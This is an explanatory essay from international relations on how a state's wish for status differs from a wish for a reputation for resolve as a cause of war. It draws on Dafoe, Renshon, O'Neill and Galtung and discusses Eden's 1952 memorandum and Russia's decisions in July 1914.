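# Status-seeking as a cause of costly conflict, and how it differs from reputation for resolve

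## What status, prestige and reputation mean

In the study of international politics, status-seeking is the effort of a state or its leaders to raise or protect the state's place in a ranking of states. Writers have long connected it with war. Thucydides named honour, alongside fear and interest, as a motive that led Athens to hold on to its empire, and Hobbes counted glory among the principal causes of quarrel (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014, *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*). Political scientists and politicians both speak of status, standing, prestige and reputation, but politicians rarely say which they mean. The choice of word matters because wanting others to rank a state highly is different from wanting them to believe that it will not back down, though either can lead to a fight over something of little value.

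Fighting of any kind needs explaining because, as Fearon (1995) notes in *Rationalist explanations for war*, wars are costly yet recur. If two sides could foresee the result, both would do better to agree on it beforehand than to fight. An explanation of a war must therefore show why they did not settle within the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both prefer to fighting.

### A very minor commitment

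In June 1952 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, sent the cabinet a memorandum on reducing the country's overseas obligations to what it could afford (printed in Goldsworthy 1994, *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire 1951-1957*). Most of it concerns larger commitments, such as the defence of Germany and the Suez Canal, but one short passage discusses the Falkland Islands Dependencies, the Antarctic and sub-Antarctic territories that Britain governed from the Falklands. Eden called them "a very minor commitment" that Britain could try to pass to the United States, but he advised against trying. He warned that publicly admitting Britain could not keep them would lose the country prestige "wholly out of proportion to the saving in money" and might start a scramble among the many claimants to British territory. Renshon (2017), in the introduction to *Fighting for Status*,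 quotes this warning as a foreshadowing of the later Falklands war, as if Eden had been writing about the Falklands themselves rather than only the Dependencies.

Keeping the territory carried some risk. On 1 February 1952 a British survey ship landed a civilian party at Hope Bay, in Antarctica, to re-establish a base, and an Argentine party already ashore forced the men back on board. History Today's *A Cold War* reports that the governor of the Falklands cabled London that this "presumably constitutes an act of war", but no war followed. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard, *HC Deb 20 February 1952 vol 496 c21W*, the Argentine foreign ministry explained at once that its commander had acted in error, Britain handed over a note of protest, and the governor went to Hope Bay in a frigate, after which the British had their base again. Four months later Eden advised the cabinet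 to keep the territory for the sake of prestige, even though that meant keeping the dispute.

### Words for what others think

Dafoe and colleagues blame "semantic confusion" for much of the trouble in this field and offer definitions. A *reputation* is a belief about a trait or tendency of an actor, based on that actor's past behaviour. States can have reputations for repaying debts, for keeping treaties or for ruthlessness. A *reputation for resolve* is the belief that an actor is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes, and it may not extend to other classes. For example, a government that has fought for every colony may not have convinced anyone that it will fight for an ally.

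*Status* is an actor's position relative to a comparison group, as members of that group commonly believe it to be, and the deference that comes with that position. It can be a place in an order (the second most powerful state) or membership of a class (a great power). *Standing* is narrower and means position in a hierarchy where those below defer to those above. People who write about status and war usually mean standing. *Recognition* is treatment by others that accepts an actor's claim to a given status. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth (2014), in *Status in World Politics*, add that the deference must be voluntary and that it is visible in state visits, summit meetings and seats in select groups such as the G8.

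*Prestige* has the least settled meaning of these words. Some writers use it as a synonym for status, and Eden seems to have done much the same. The game theorist Barry O'Neill defines it more precisely in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*. In his terms, a country has quality if it is accomplished, a reputation if the members of its group think it is, and prestige if the members think that the others think it is.

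Dafoe and colleagues argue that leaders can win reputation or prestige through their own efforts, whereas the community grants status. Status tends to move with reputation and prestige where institutions are weak, but can diverge from them where institutions are strong. For example, a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council depends little on what its holder did last year. Paul and colleagues observe that France held such a seat after the Second World War because the existing great powers treated it as one of themselves, not because of its material strength at the time.

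Status can belong to a leader or to a state. Renshon treats the two as interchangeable because he assumes that leaders identify with the rank of the state they represent. Doing the same with reputation is riskier, since observers may draw conclusions about one prime minister and then judge the next one separately.

### Beliefs about beliefs

O'Neill's definition of prestige relies on a distinction between orders of belief. A first-order belief is what an observer thinks about an actor. A second-order belief is what an observer thinks other observers think about the actor, and higher orders follow the same pattern.

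Suppose that two states each privately consider a neighbour's showy navy worthless, but each thinks the other admires it. At a conference, both give the neighbour's envoy the best seat because neither wants to be the only one to withhold it. Then the navy's flagship sinks at its moorings during a fleet review, while both states' ambassadors watch from the same platform. The ambassadors learn nothing new about the navy, but each learns that the other now knows it is worthless, so the two states give the envoy a less prominent seat at the next conference.

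In that story the orders of belief disagree at first, which is why the deference is so fragile. Usually they agree, and Dafoe and colleagues call such beliefs *common beliefs*, or common knowledge if they are also true. Status in the full sense needs common beliefs, so it makes little sense to say "I have high status but nobody realises it." The same reasoning explains why a humiliation does less damage when each witness is unsure whether anyone else saw it, and it lends some support to Eden's worry about a *public* admission. Officials in several capitals may well have suspected in 1952 that Britain was overstretched, but after a transfer of territory each of them would have known that the others knew.

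Prestige also seems to attach to achievements that a country clearly either has or lacks. O'Neill searched databases of historical studies for things that had won countries prestige, and found overseas colonies, aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners, space programmes and the first ascent of Everest. Literacy and a richer cultural life matter more to most citizens, but they improve gradually, so no one can be sure when everybody else has noticed. He argues that a clear public threshold gives each observer confidence in what the others believe. The evidence is only suggestive, because a search for things that brought prestige leaves out the clear-cut achievements that brought none.

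Power does not depend on shared beliefs. O'Neill develops the contrast in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Renshon's book. He defines a party as having the power to bring about an event if it has an available action that would succeed if taken for that purpose. An undetected submarine gives its owner the power to sink a ship whatever anyone else believes. The owner has to know about the submarine, and it often helps if the target does too, because a threat may then be enough, but nobody else needs to know.

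Power and status also work in different ways. To exercise power, someone has to do something definite, such as give an order, pay a bribe or make a threat. Status works more diffusely, and its holder may do nothing. O'Neill points out that people still speak of Hemingway's status as a writer, though Hemingway is dead. Power of this kind also doesn't rank people. In a folk tale that O'Neill borrows, a pig refuses to jump a stile and delays the woman driving it home until she finds a roundabout way to make it jump. Each has power over what happens to the other, but it would be odd to conclude that either outranks the other.

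Renshon had defined power as a general capacity to control the behaviour of others, which sounds close to being somebody's superior. O'Neill objects that this brings power too close to status. The objection matters because if status were only a measure of material strength, explaining a war by status would add nothing to a balance-of-power explanation.

### A ranking with uneven gaps

Status is a *positional good*, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others, so one actor's gain is another's loss. All states can grow richer at the same time, but they cannot all rise in rank. If five states enter an arms race, they will still fill ranks one to five when it ends, however much they have spent. Status that comes from belonging to a club is slightly less positional. Existing states lose almost nothing, for example, when a colony becomes a recognised state. But as Paul and colleagues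 put it, "If every state is a great power, none is," so the members of a select club have a reason to keep it small.

Renshon inferred that status is ordinal, a bare ranking of first, second and third, from the fact that not everyone can have high status. O'Neill replies that this fact shows only that a measure of status has to be relative to the group. Calling a scale ordinal is a stronger claim, that comparing the sizes of the gaps has no meaning. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and that ranking is ordinal only because a scratch is easy to see on a field trip. In a laboratory they could measure how deep the scratch goes. People defer to one another in different degrees, so gaps in status also have sizes that could be measured.

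Predicting how much a state would risk to rise one place requires knowing the gaps in status between states as well as their order. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four states share 100 points of status. In one system they hold 40, 38, 12 and 10 points, and in another they hold 70, 12, 10 and 8. The order is the same in both, and a gain for one state is always a loss for the rest. But a second-placed state that changes places with the leader gains 2 points in the first system and 58 in the second.

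In his response, Renshon largely conceded the point. He agreed that during the Cold War the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union was much smaller than the distance between the Soviet Union and the third-ranked state. He kept the ordinal measure on practical grounds, because most of what researchers can observe is which state defers to which. Contrary to an ordinal view, he had already written with Dafoe and colleagues that status often has gaps of different sizes, and that hegemony is the name for an especially large gap at the top.

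O'Neill defines status as a scale that assigns numbers to the members of a group and meets three conditions. First, members generally believe that those with higher numbers have more of the attributes the group values, generally believe that others believe this, and so on. Second, they generally feel more esteem for those with higher numbers and defer to them more. Third, they generally believe that members deserve this esteem and deference.

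He checks a definition by looking for something that meets every condition but one and asking whether it still counts as status. His test case is celebrity. Some stars are bigger than others, so there is a hierarchy. Everyone knows who the celebrities are and knows that everyone else knows. But the public may follow a celebrity's private life without thinking any better of the person. Most people would hesitate to call that status, so esteem belongs in the definition.

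The condition about desert is more open to dispute, since a group might defer to its strongest member out of habit, without thinking about merit. But it is hard to do without, because a state with a status deficit believes that others give it less status than it is due, and that complaint appeals to a norm about who is due what. Renshon writes of the status that states expect and deserve, and O'Neill reasonably asks why Renshon's definition leaves out the idea of desert. Nuclear weapons are an awkward case under either version, because many governments have wanted them for prestige while agreeing that the world would be better if fewer states had them.

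### Compared with whom

A state's *reference group* is the group it compares itself with. The economist Robert Frank observed that status is local for individuals, meaning that people compare themselves with those near them rather than with all of humanity. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of states, with China more likely to compare itself with Russia and the United States than with Belize or Yemen. Shared history, culture, religion or strategic interests might define such a group. Renshon builds his theory on this idea, defining a "status community" as a hierarchy of the actors a state sees itself as competing with. This definition lets him include small states, which most earlier research left out on the assumption that only great powers care about rank.

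Renshon's reviewers accept the principle but doubt that one group per state is enough. In Levy and colleagues' roundtable, Robert Trager gives the example of Prussia, which competed with the other German states and the great powers of Europe at the same time. Frederick the Great used to say that a monkey belonged on his family's coat of arms because Prussia could only ape the great powers. Kathleen Powers adds that the group a state wants to join may matter to it as much as the group it is in. Renshon agreed that this was a significant problem for his method, which places each state in only one community each year.

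Identifying the reference group also helps in interpreting Eden's memorandum. Elsewhere in it, he described the danger that Britain would "sink to the level of a second-class Power", and the opinions that counted were those of the United States, the Commonwealth and Western Europe. Argentina did not meaningfully belong to that group. In his warning about a scramble, Eden feared that claimants who saw Britain give up one territory would reach for others. This was a worry about Britain's reputation for resolve, or perhaps just for strength; he cared little about how the claimants ranked Britain. He expressed the two worries in consecutive sentences, and a quotation alone does not show which of them moved him.

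### Rank for its own sake, and for what it brings

A leader may value status intrinsically, for the satisfaction of ranking high, or instrumentally, for what others' deference makes possible. Renshon thinks both motives are nearly always present. People evolved to enjoy higher status, and it also brings security, wealth and influence.

Eden's memorandum treats status almost entirely as a means to other ends. In the text that Goldsworthy prints, he tells the cabinet that the attitude of Britain's allies will depend largely on its "status as a world Power" and on their belief that it is ready to support them. He says that Britain has acquired prestige and also "a right to American consideration" in Far Eastern affairs by sending forces to Korea. Eden may also have cared about rank for itself, but a paper written to justify expenditure is unlikely to show that, so the absence of wounded pride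 proves little.

Dafoe and colleagues call the debate over which motive is at work "largely futile", because the usual evidence does not separate them. Status-seeking can be calculated even if concern for status varies between cultures, is driven by anger, or ends in disaster, though scholars have treated each of these as proof that it was not. Seeking status often means accepting a loss now to gain deference later, and a reasonable gamble can end badly. Anger may even be useful. During the Cold War the United States threatened nuclear war if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, although carrying out the threat would have been suicidal. A government that others expect to be too enraged or too proud to reconsider can make such a threat believable, and so may never have to carry it out.

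That is a strong argument against inferring motives from behaviour, but a weaker one for dropping the distinction. A government that wants rank only for the influence it brings should, in principle, accept the same influence by another route, such as a treaty or a payment, while one that wants the rank itself has no reason to accept the substitute.

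## How wanting rank differs from wanting to look resolute

Asking what a government would accept instead also helps to distinguish a wish for status from a wish for a reputation for resolve. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe 2012) defines resolve as the probability that an actor would go to war over a given dispute. A reputation for resolve is then other people's estimate of that probability. This definition does not include rank, so a small state that would obviously go to war over its border has an excellent reputation for resolve on that issue but may still rank low among states.

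When Pericles urged the Athenians to reject a Spartan ultimatum in 431 BCE, his argument was almost purely about resolve. In the speech, which Dafoe quotes, he admitted that the demand looked like a trifle, but warned that if Athens yielded out of fear it would "immediately be required to make another concession", and a greater one. An argument from status would have been about how yielding would affect Athens's standing among the Greek cities, and it would have held even if Sparta never made another demand.

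| | Reputation for resolve | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the actor seeks | A belief that it will not back down in a certain class of disputes | A higher place in its reference group, with the deference that goes with it |
| Whose beliefs matter | Likely challengers, and allies that rely on it | The reference group, including what members think the others think |
| Can all gain at once? | Yes, at least in defending what they already hold | No |
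| What would satisfy it | An end to challenges | Recognition |
| Which opponent it would choose | One that may come back, or that future challengers are watching | One of equal or higher rank that it can beat |

If every state in a region convinces its neighbours that it will fight for its own territory, nobody invades and all of them are better off. But when two states claim the same territory, they cannot both benefit in that dispute from a reputation for standing firm, even if both have one. Dafoe and colleagues write that conflict is often a "contest of expectations", in which A gets its way by convincing B that A will stand firm. If neither state gives way, they may fight.

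A challenger acts on its own estimate of a state's resolve, whether or not others share it, but status depends on agreement across the group. Joslyn Barnhart, one of Renshon's reviewers in Levy and colleagues, asks whether some observers matter more than others. Renshon replies that most of the group must eventually agree, but that a few leading states may serve as "belief entrepreneurs". If China, the United States, Russia, India and Brazil all began to treat France as ranking above the United Kingdom, other states might eventually follow. A government that wants status may therefore try to impress the same few powerful states that it would want to deter.

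A government worried about resolve usually resists whoever makes a demand, rather than picking its opponent. It has the most reason to resist a challenger it expects to meet again. The political scientist Todd Sechser expected this to apply to challengers that are nearby, are militarily powerful or have a record of aggression. According to Dafoe and colleagues, he found that states are more likely to resist threats from such challengers.

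A government that wants status has more freedom to choose its target. Renshon expects that one that thinks its rank is too low will attack a weaker state of similar or higher rank. Trager, in Levy and colleagues, objects that beating a weaker state is easy and so should not impress anybody. One answer, suggested by Barnhart, is that observers may judge a state's chances of winning by its rank because military strength is hard to measure. The ideal target would then be a state that has kept its rank while its army has decayed. This is plausible, but it requires the attacker to see the decay when observers do not.

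A state may fight over something of little value either to gain rank or to look resolute. Dafoe and colleagues cite an argument by George Downs and Michael Jones that observers generalise more from an action the further it departs from the actor's evident interests. Fighting for a rich port shows only that a state wants the port, so fighting for a barren rock gives observers more of a hint of how it might behave elsewhere. A government that wanted only to look resolute might therefore choose the rock, even though people tend to suspect status-seeking when a state fights over something worthless.

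### Four thought experiments

Much behaviour fits both motives, so to tell them apart we need cases in which they lead to different choices. Real cases of this kind are harder to find than hypothetical ones.

Suppose two states dispute an island that is worth 10 to one of them. If that state fights, it is certain to win the island but will suffer losses of 14. If it concedes, it gets nothing. For the island alone, fighting would leave it 4 worse off than conceding. If fighting also brings a benefit of 6 by deterring later challengers, it yields 10 + 6 − 14 = 2, so the government fights. But if both states know that neither will ever have another dispute with anyone, there is nobody left to deter, and the government concedes. If the 6 comes from higher status instead, fighting yields 2 even in this last dispute, because other states will still be there to rank it.

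Real governments seldom know whether another challenge is coming. If they put the probability at *p*, the deterrence benefit is worth 6*p*, and fighting is worthwhile only when 10 + 6*p* − 14 > 0, or *p* is above two-thirds. A government that wants to look resolute should therefore become more willing to fight as it expects more disputes, a pattern researchers can look for. Dafoe and colleagues cite, for example, Barbara Walter's work on civil wars, which found that governments have more reason to build a reputation for resisting separatists when many other groups might make similar claims to valuable land.

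Dafoe looked for the pattern in individual leaders. A leader who has just taken office has a short record and a long future, so a reputation should be worth more to that leader now than it will be years later. He predicted that new leaders would use force more readily, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more of them. The data supported each prediction, with fairly large effects. This is good evidence that expected future dealings matter, but weaker evidence against status as a motive, since a new leader also has more years in which to enjoy a higher rank.

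In a second version of the island dispute, the rival gives up its claim in a letter that no other state will ever see. The rival's leaders have learned that the other government would not back down. If they are the only likely future challengers, a government that wants a reputation for resolve now has one. A government that wants status has gained very little besides the island, because the other states in the group don't know about the concession and so can't revise their ranking. It should be willing to give back a corner of the island in return for a public announcement of the concession.

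German leaders before 1914 showed such a preference. Barnhart notes in Levy and colleagues that at one stage they wanted any concessions from Britain and France made public. But a state with several possible challengers may want publicity either for status or to look resolute, since it can deter them all only if they all hear of the concessions. The secret letter separates the two motives cleanly only if the rival is the only state worth deterring.

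A state can lose status even when it is not in a dispute. Suppose a rival overtakes it by building an airliner that everyone admires. A government that cares about status has lost something, because one state's rise in a ranking means another's fall. The airliner gives a government that cares only about looking resolute nothing to regret, since a reputation for resolve can suffer only where others think that someone's resolve is at stake. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this condition with the Senkaku islands, which Japan holds and China claims. If nobody thought that the American commitment to defend Japan covered the islands, the United States would lose little reputation by failing to defend them. The example must involve something with little military use, such as an airliner, because a rival that rose by doubling its army would also alarm a government that cared only about safety.

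Finally, the other states might offer the government a permanent seat on a council of leading powers if it drops its claim to the island. A government that wants status should be tempted, since the seat may raise its rank more than the island would, without any deaths. A government that wants to look resolute should hesitate, because it would be backing down in public, and future challengers would learn that it will trade away its claims. If the offer came without the condition, a government that wants to look resolute might gladly take the seat and keep fighting for the island. One that wanted only status would have less reason to keep fighting once it had the rank.

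In this last case, however, the seat might be worth little if the council's members despised the state for giving up a claim to get it. Their reaction would depend on what the group admires, and groups of states have often admired a willingness to fight.

### When high rank requires resolve

Dafoe observes that in most eras states have upheld their standing by being willing to use force to defend their rights. Where this is so, high status requires a reputation for resolve. A government may then fight to look resolute for the sake of status, without expecting to deter anyone.

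Dafoe and colleagues point out that high-status states face more expectations about when to show resolve than low-status states do. They also argue that observers learn most from behaviour that surprises them. If a great power gives way to a minor one, observers revise their opinion of its resolve and perhaps of its rank, whereas the reverse surprises nobody and changes neither state's position much. Concern for status can therefore give a great power reason to treat a quarrel as a test of resolve when a smaller state could safely ignore it. Status also affects reputation, since people describe and remember a state's past conduct more kindly once it ranks high.

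Resolve alone does not bring high status, since a small state can be known for its stubbornness and still rank low. But where high rank requires resolve, a government that wants status and one that wants to deter challengers will act alike in most open clashes. Both will refuse the first small demand and want others to see them do it. They differ mainly when there is no clash, as when a government builds an airliner to win admiration, or when there is nobody left to deter.

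These differences may depend on assuming that governments enjoy rank for its own sake. A government might instead want status only so that others will give way to it later. Dafoe and colleagues write that high-status actors are sometimes simply those whom everyone expects to stand firm against actors below them. Status of that kind is little more than a widely shared reputation for resolve. In the worked example, the benefit of 6 from status would then consist of easier disputes in future, and it would disappear in the last dispute, as the deterrence benefit did.

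The objection is correct for a government with only that aim, and the last dispute cannot separate the motives. But states also defer to one another over matters that nobody would fight about. They consult a leading power before a conference, invite it to join select groups and give weight to its opinion, and they can continue to do so after the last dispute. In the example, the government still fights the last dispute if more than 4 of the 6 comes from this kind of treatment or from plain enjoyment of rank, and concedes if less than 4 does. The thought experiment therefore measures how much of the value of status depends on future disputes.

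A state that wants rank only for the benefits it brings still cares about its position relative to others. If a rival with an admired airliner overtakes it, others may consult the rival first, even though they think the overtaken state is as willing to fight as ever. Some groups also admire qualities unrelated to force. Levy, introducing the roundtable in Levy and colleagues, mentions status hierarchies based on environmental or humanitarian issues and cites research on Norway's search for standing. A country could lead one of these hierarchies even if everyone expected it to back down in a military crisis.

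Status sought for its uses is therefore, at most, the same as reputation in general, whether for generosity, competence or whatever else the group values. This is easy to confuse with reputation for resolve because scholars have written so much about resolve. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, criticises the field for focusing on resolve and neglecting other important kinds of reputation.

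### Sazonov in July 1914

On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary delivered an ultimatum to Serbia, after the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The next day the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the Council of Ministers that Russia had a historic mission to protect Serbia and the other Slavs of the Balkans. If Russia failed to protect them, he said, its prestige in the Balkans would collapse, others would consider it "a decadent State", and it would "henceforth have to take second place among the Powers".

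In Levy and colleagues, Levy quotes the speech from Renshon's book to show how much two readings can differ. Renshon, drawing on other evidence as well, concludes that Russia's leaders saw the conflict as mostly about status, with very little of material value at stake. Levy and his co-author William Mulligan concluded instead that Russian leaders feared concessions would damage Russia's reputation for resolve, weaken its influence in the Balkans and shift the balance of power against it.

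The speech supports both readings. "Second place among the Powers" refers to rank. Prestige in the Balkans is harder to classify, because Sazonov may have meant that Serbia and its neighbours would stop trusting Russia to protect them, which would be a loss of reputation as a reliable ally. 1914-1918-online's *Sazonov, Sergei Dmitrievich* reports that he also told the ministers Germany and Austria had taken five years of Russian concessions as signs of weakness, so further concessions would not guarantee peace. Pericles made a similar argument to the Athenians. But Sazonov also presented firmness as the only way to avoid becoming a second-rate power. He may have believed that Russia's rank depended on its resolve. In that case, Renshon is right about the goal, and Levy and Mulligan are right about part of the means.

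Sazonov's report to the tsar a day later is good evidence for Levy and Mulligan. In it he said little about status or honour, and gave Russia's "sole aim" as preventing Austrian hegemony in the Balkans, because the European balance of power was in danger. The words "sole aim" are stronger evidence than the near-silence about status. Dafoe and colleagues warn that documents leave out what everyone involved already takes for granted, and Nicholas II hardly needed to be told that Russia was a great power and ought to remain one.

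On 2 August Sazonov (1914), in *The July Crisis*, gave the public both kinds of reason, saying that Russia could accept neither the humiliation of Serbia nor Austria's attempt at hegemony. In ten days he had given three audiences a different mixture of motives each. He wanted something from each audience, so none of the three statements is reliable evidence of his actual motives.

Other officials' words are also hard to interpret. Econlib, an economics website, quotes Nicholas de Basily, the deputy head of the Russian foreign ministry, who wrote that backing down would have been "cowardice" and "a humiliation". "Cowardice" suggests a lack of resolve and "humiliation" a loss of standing, and he probably did not separate the two. The same article quotes the Austrian ambassador, Count Thurn, who had warned during an earlier Balkan crisis that no Russian government could survive another defeat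 like the one in 1909, when Russia gave way over Austria's annexation of Bosnia. His warning introduces a third motive, because ministers who feared for their own positions at home would have talked about humiliation whether or not they cared how foreigners ranked Russia.

Scholars also conflate the two motives. To support the claim that concern for reputation leads to war, Dafoe cites Richard Ned Lebow's finding that 73 of 94 wars had standing or revenge as their main motive. But standing is distinct from resolve, and the desire for it is a rival explanation for war. Dafoe also defines national honour as a country's status combined with its reputation for resolve. He and Devin Caughey found that American presidents from the South, a region with a "culture of honour", behaved in international disputes as leaders more concerned with their reputation for resolve would. The comparison is ingenious,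 but if honour includes both status and reputation for resolve, it cannot show which mattered to those presidents.

Asking whether fighting earns a reputation does not help much either. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press each searched historical records for signs that leaders judged a rival's credibility by its past behaviour, and found few. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that this shows reputations do not form, partly because leaders who expect to suffer most from backing down tend not to do it, so the record contains few of the cases that would reveal the damage. Even if Hopf, Mercer and Press are right, Sazonov could have fought because he believed that fighting would earn him a reputation.

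The Russian ministers' decisions are more informative than their statements. According to 1914-1918-online, the Council resolved to ask Austria for more time, to advise Serbia to be conciliatory without jeopardising its independence, and to ask the tsar to begin preparing for war. The ministers were thus willing to let a country under their protection publicly accept much of a humiliating ultimatum. This is hard to explain by status alone, and somewhat hard to explain by resolve. It fits best with a concern about who would control Serbia. But the evidence is modest, because a government that expects war also has reason to look reasonable beforehand.

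Records of how ministers weighed settlements that satisfied only one of the two motives would be better evidence. Austria might have promised Russia in secret to respect Serbia's independence, while Serbia submitted in public. That would have protected the balance of power and shown Vienna that Russia was firm, but lowered Russia's standing somewhat. Or the great powers might have held a conference that treated Russia as an equal and gave it a prominent part in the settlement, but left Austria in effective control of Serbia. If the ministers' private papers showed that they would have accepted the secret promise and refused the conference, that would strongly support Levy and Mulligan's reading, while the opposite preference would support Renshon's.

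It would also help to know whose opinions the ministers followed most closely. Fear of looking weak should have made them ask what Vienna and Berlin would demand next, but if they cared about rank, they should have been just as curious about the views of governments that had no quarrel with Russia and were never likely to challenge it. It also matters how they reacted in quieter years when Austria or Germany gained prestige in a matter where Russia had made no commitment and faced no new danger. Resentment then would be hard to explain by a concern for resolve.

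## Why a state that feels ranked too low might use force

Resentment of a low rank does not by itself explain a war. Most governments would like a higher place than they have, and in most years most of them fight nobody. Getting from the grievance to the use of force takes several steps, which are easier to check one at a time:

1. The state believes that others rank it below its due.
2. It values the missing rank enough to pay a high price for it.
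3. Force can change what other states commonly believe about its rank.
4. Cheaper ways of rising look closed, or too slow.

If all four premises hold, the state is more likely to fight than a similar state that is content with its rank. It may still stay at peace, because the losses from a war may be too great.

Some invented figures show how the premises work together. Suppose the missing rank is worth 20 to a government. A war has an even chance of winning the rank and would bring losses worth 8, so its expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2. A space programme has a 30 per cent chance and would use resources worth 2, so its expected value is 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4, and the government chooses the space programme. Then the leading states make it known that a space programme will not earn the government a place among them, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. The programme's expected value is now 0.05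 × 20 − 2 = −1, so the government goes to war, although its grievance, ambition and army have not changed.

### What a state thinks it is due

Renshon assumes that a government judges what rank it deserves by its other assets, mainly military and economic strength, so a state with the fourth-strongest army expects to rank about fourth. But governments can use other standards. *A Structural Theory of Aggression* (Galtung, 1964) gives the example of Italy, which thought its territory too small for a country with such a glorious past.

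Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, saw that this makes the first premise too easy to satisfy. After a war, a patient researcher will always find some scale on which the aggressor ranked lower than on the others. His remedy was to choose the scales beforehand, for example from statesmen's speeches or opinion polls, and to count the aggrieved states that stayed at peace as well as those that fought. *The Grammar of Status Competition* (Beaumont 2020) also notes that international hierarchies are notoriously ambiguous, so a state may be wrong about where others rank it. A mistaken grievance can still motivate a government, but researchers then need evidence of what its leaders believed before the war.

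The traditional view, as Anne Clunan describes it in *Why Status Matters in World Politics*, contradicts the second premise. It holds that a rising power stays peaceful as long as it profits from the existing order, which leaves status no independent role. The political scientist Steven Ward disagrees, pointing to states that turned against orders under which they were growing richer and safer. He argues that several of them would have been more secure if they had not pressed their challenge. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because leaders can make their country less safe without expecting to.

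If every government values rank, that alone cannot explain why some fight and others do not. Renshon argues that the concern varies in strength and grows when a government thinks it is ranked lower than it deserves, which makes the second premise depend on the first.

### How a war could raise a state's rank

Renshon's theory is mainly a defence of the third premise. Leaders are too busy to revise their view of every other state after every meeting or trade figure, so they revise it after large shocks. To change a state's rank, he argues, an event must be public, so that observers know what other observers have seen. It must also be dramatic enough to hold their attention, and its meaning must be clear. A war is public and dramatic, and a victory that few expected is fairly clear evidence that observers had ranked the winner too low. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* seems to support this,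 since it describes victory as historically the principal means of gaining standing.

The meaning of a war is often unclear. Observers may take a quick victory as evidence that the winner is strong, that the loser was weak, or that the winner is dangerous. Status also involves esteem, which a conqueror may lose. Kathleen Powers suggests in Levy and colleagues that winning wars might raise a state's rank among great powers but not in a community of states that avoid intervention. Jonathan Mercer doubts that victory much impresses anyone except the winner's own citizens.

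One reply is that leaders only have to *believe* that a war will raise their state's rank. That belief could explain a single war, but it is a less convincing explanation for a pattern over two centuries. Powers asks why states would keep fighting for rank if fighting never raised it. Renshon finds statistical evidence that it does, on average.

Joslyn Barnhart replies instead that starting a conflict may show a state's confidence in itself and its willingness to make sacrifices for a higher rank, even if it shows little about its army. Renshon found this compelling and summed it up as "act like a great power until others recognize that you are one". But great powers also hold conferences, give aid and send expeditions to the poles, so if imitation raises a state's rank, it is less clear why the state should imitate their wars rather than these other activities.

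### Why not something cheaper?

In the same roundtable, Robert Trager lists aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and leading positions in international bodies as other ways to gain status, and Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko have described strategies for rising without war. A rising state can also wait, because its power is growing and a war next decade should go better than a war now. *The Policy World Meets Academia*, an article on American policy towards Russia, says that a challenger might start a war before power has shifted in its favour, but for reasons that are "hard to fathom".

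A state that feels ranked too low might use force partly because rank is relative. When it rises, higher-ranked states lose standing, so they have a reason to refuse a peaceful request for higher status. But they have the same reason to resist force, and the fact that rank is relative does not explain why the state would act soon rather than wait.

Ward better explains why a state would act now instead of waiting. Waiting makes sense only if rank will eventually follow power. In Ward's book, which Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 27*, the state faces a "glass ceiling" because it believes that others are holding it back for unjust reasons. If those reasons have nothing to do with its strength, growing stronger will not raise its rank. Rohan Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* (2022) suggests when states will draw that conclusion. He argues that rising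 powers cooperate with institutions that consult them fairly and let newcomers into leading positions, and challenge those that do not.

Galtung and Renshon disagree about how far other ways of gaining status must be blocked before a state uses force. Galtung expected extreme aggression only after other means had failed. He thought partly blocked means were probably the most provoking, because they raise hopes and then disappoint them. Renshon sees force as one option among several, which a government may choose first if it offers the best return. In the rocket example, Renshon's government would go to war as soon as war offered the best return, without launching a rocket first.

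### Unequal ranks

To explain where grievances about rank come from, Galtung marked each actor as a topdog (T) or an underdog (U) on several scales, such as military power, income per head, industry, education and past glory. Five scales give 2⁵, or 32, possible profiles. A TTTTT actor already has most of what the system can offer. A UUUUU actor has the most to complain about, but it lacks weapons, contacts and ideas, and may never have imagined itself at the top. Galtung took the long survival of slave and caste societies as a sign that people who rank low on every scale seldom revolt.

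Galtung therefore expected aggression to come from actors that rank high on some scales and low on others, a condition he called *rank disequilibrium* and later researchers called *status inconsistency*. One example is a state that is rich but has little say in world affairs. Bankers treat it as a topdog but diplomats treat it as an underdog, which keeps reminding it of the difference, and it compares itself with states that are high on both scales. Its wealth can pay for an army and also supplies a justification for aggression, because success on one scale seems to entitle it to a matching place on the other. Galtung thought Germany and Japan had reasoned this way when they compared their rapid industrial growth with their crowded territory. Even then, he expected war only if the culture had some practice in violence.

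The size of the mismatch matters too. Galtung added a middle rank, M, and summed the distances between each pair of ranks, so TTM scores 2 and TTU scores 4. Data on individuals suggested that mismatches have almost no effect when they are small but a steep effect when they are large.

Ranking high on one measure and low on another can also help keep the peace. A rich but weak state shares its wealth with states at the top and its weakness with states at the bottom, so it may be able to mediate between them. Galtung admitted that this older theory contradicts his own. He guessed that mediation would prevail where actors are closely integrated and have legitimate ways to rise, and that aggression would prevail where these conditions are missing, as among states. The question remains unsettled, and *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, a later assessment of his legacy, describes testing his broad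 concepts as still challenging.

### Unclear ranks

In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), the political scientist William Wohlforth argues that conflict over status depends on how power is distributed among states. When one state is far ahead, everyone can see that it ranks first, but when several are nearly level, each can point to some measure on which it leads, sincerely claim the higher rank, and take a rival's claim as a slight. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union had superb armed forces and a weak economy, and there was no formula for combining the two into a single rank. Wohlforth concludes that a world with one dominant power should be more peaceful, and that a return to two or more leading powers would make war more likely, even between states with little material reason to fight.

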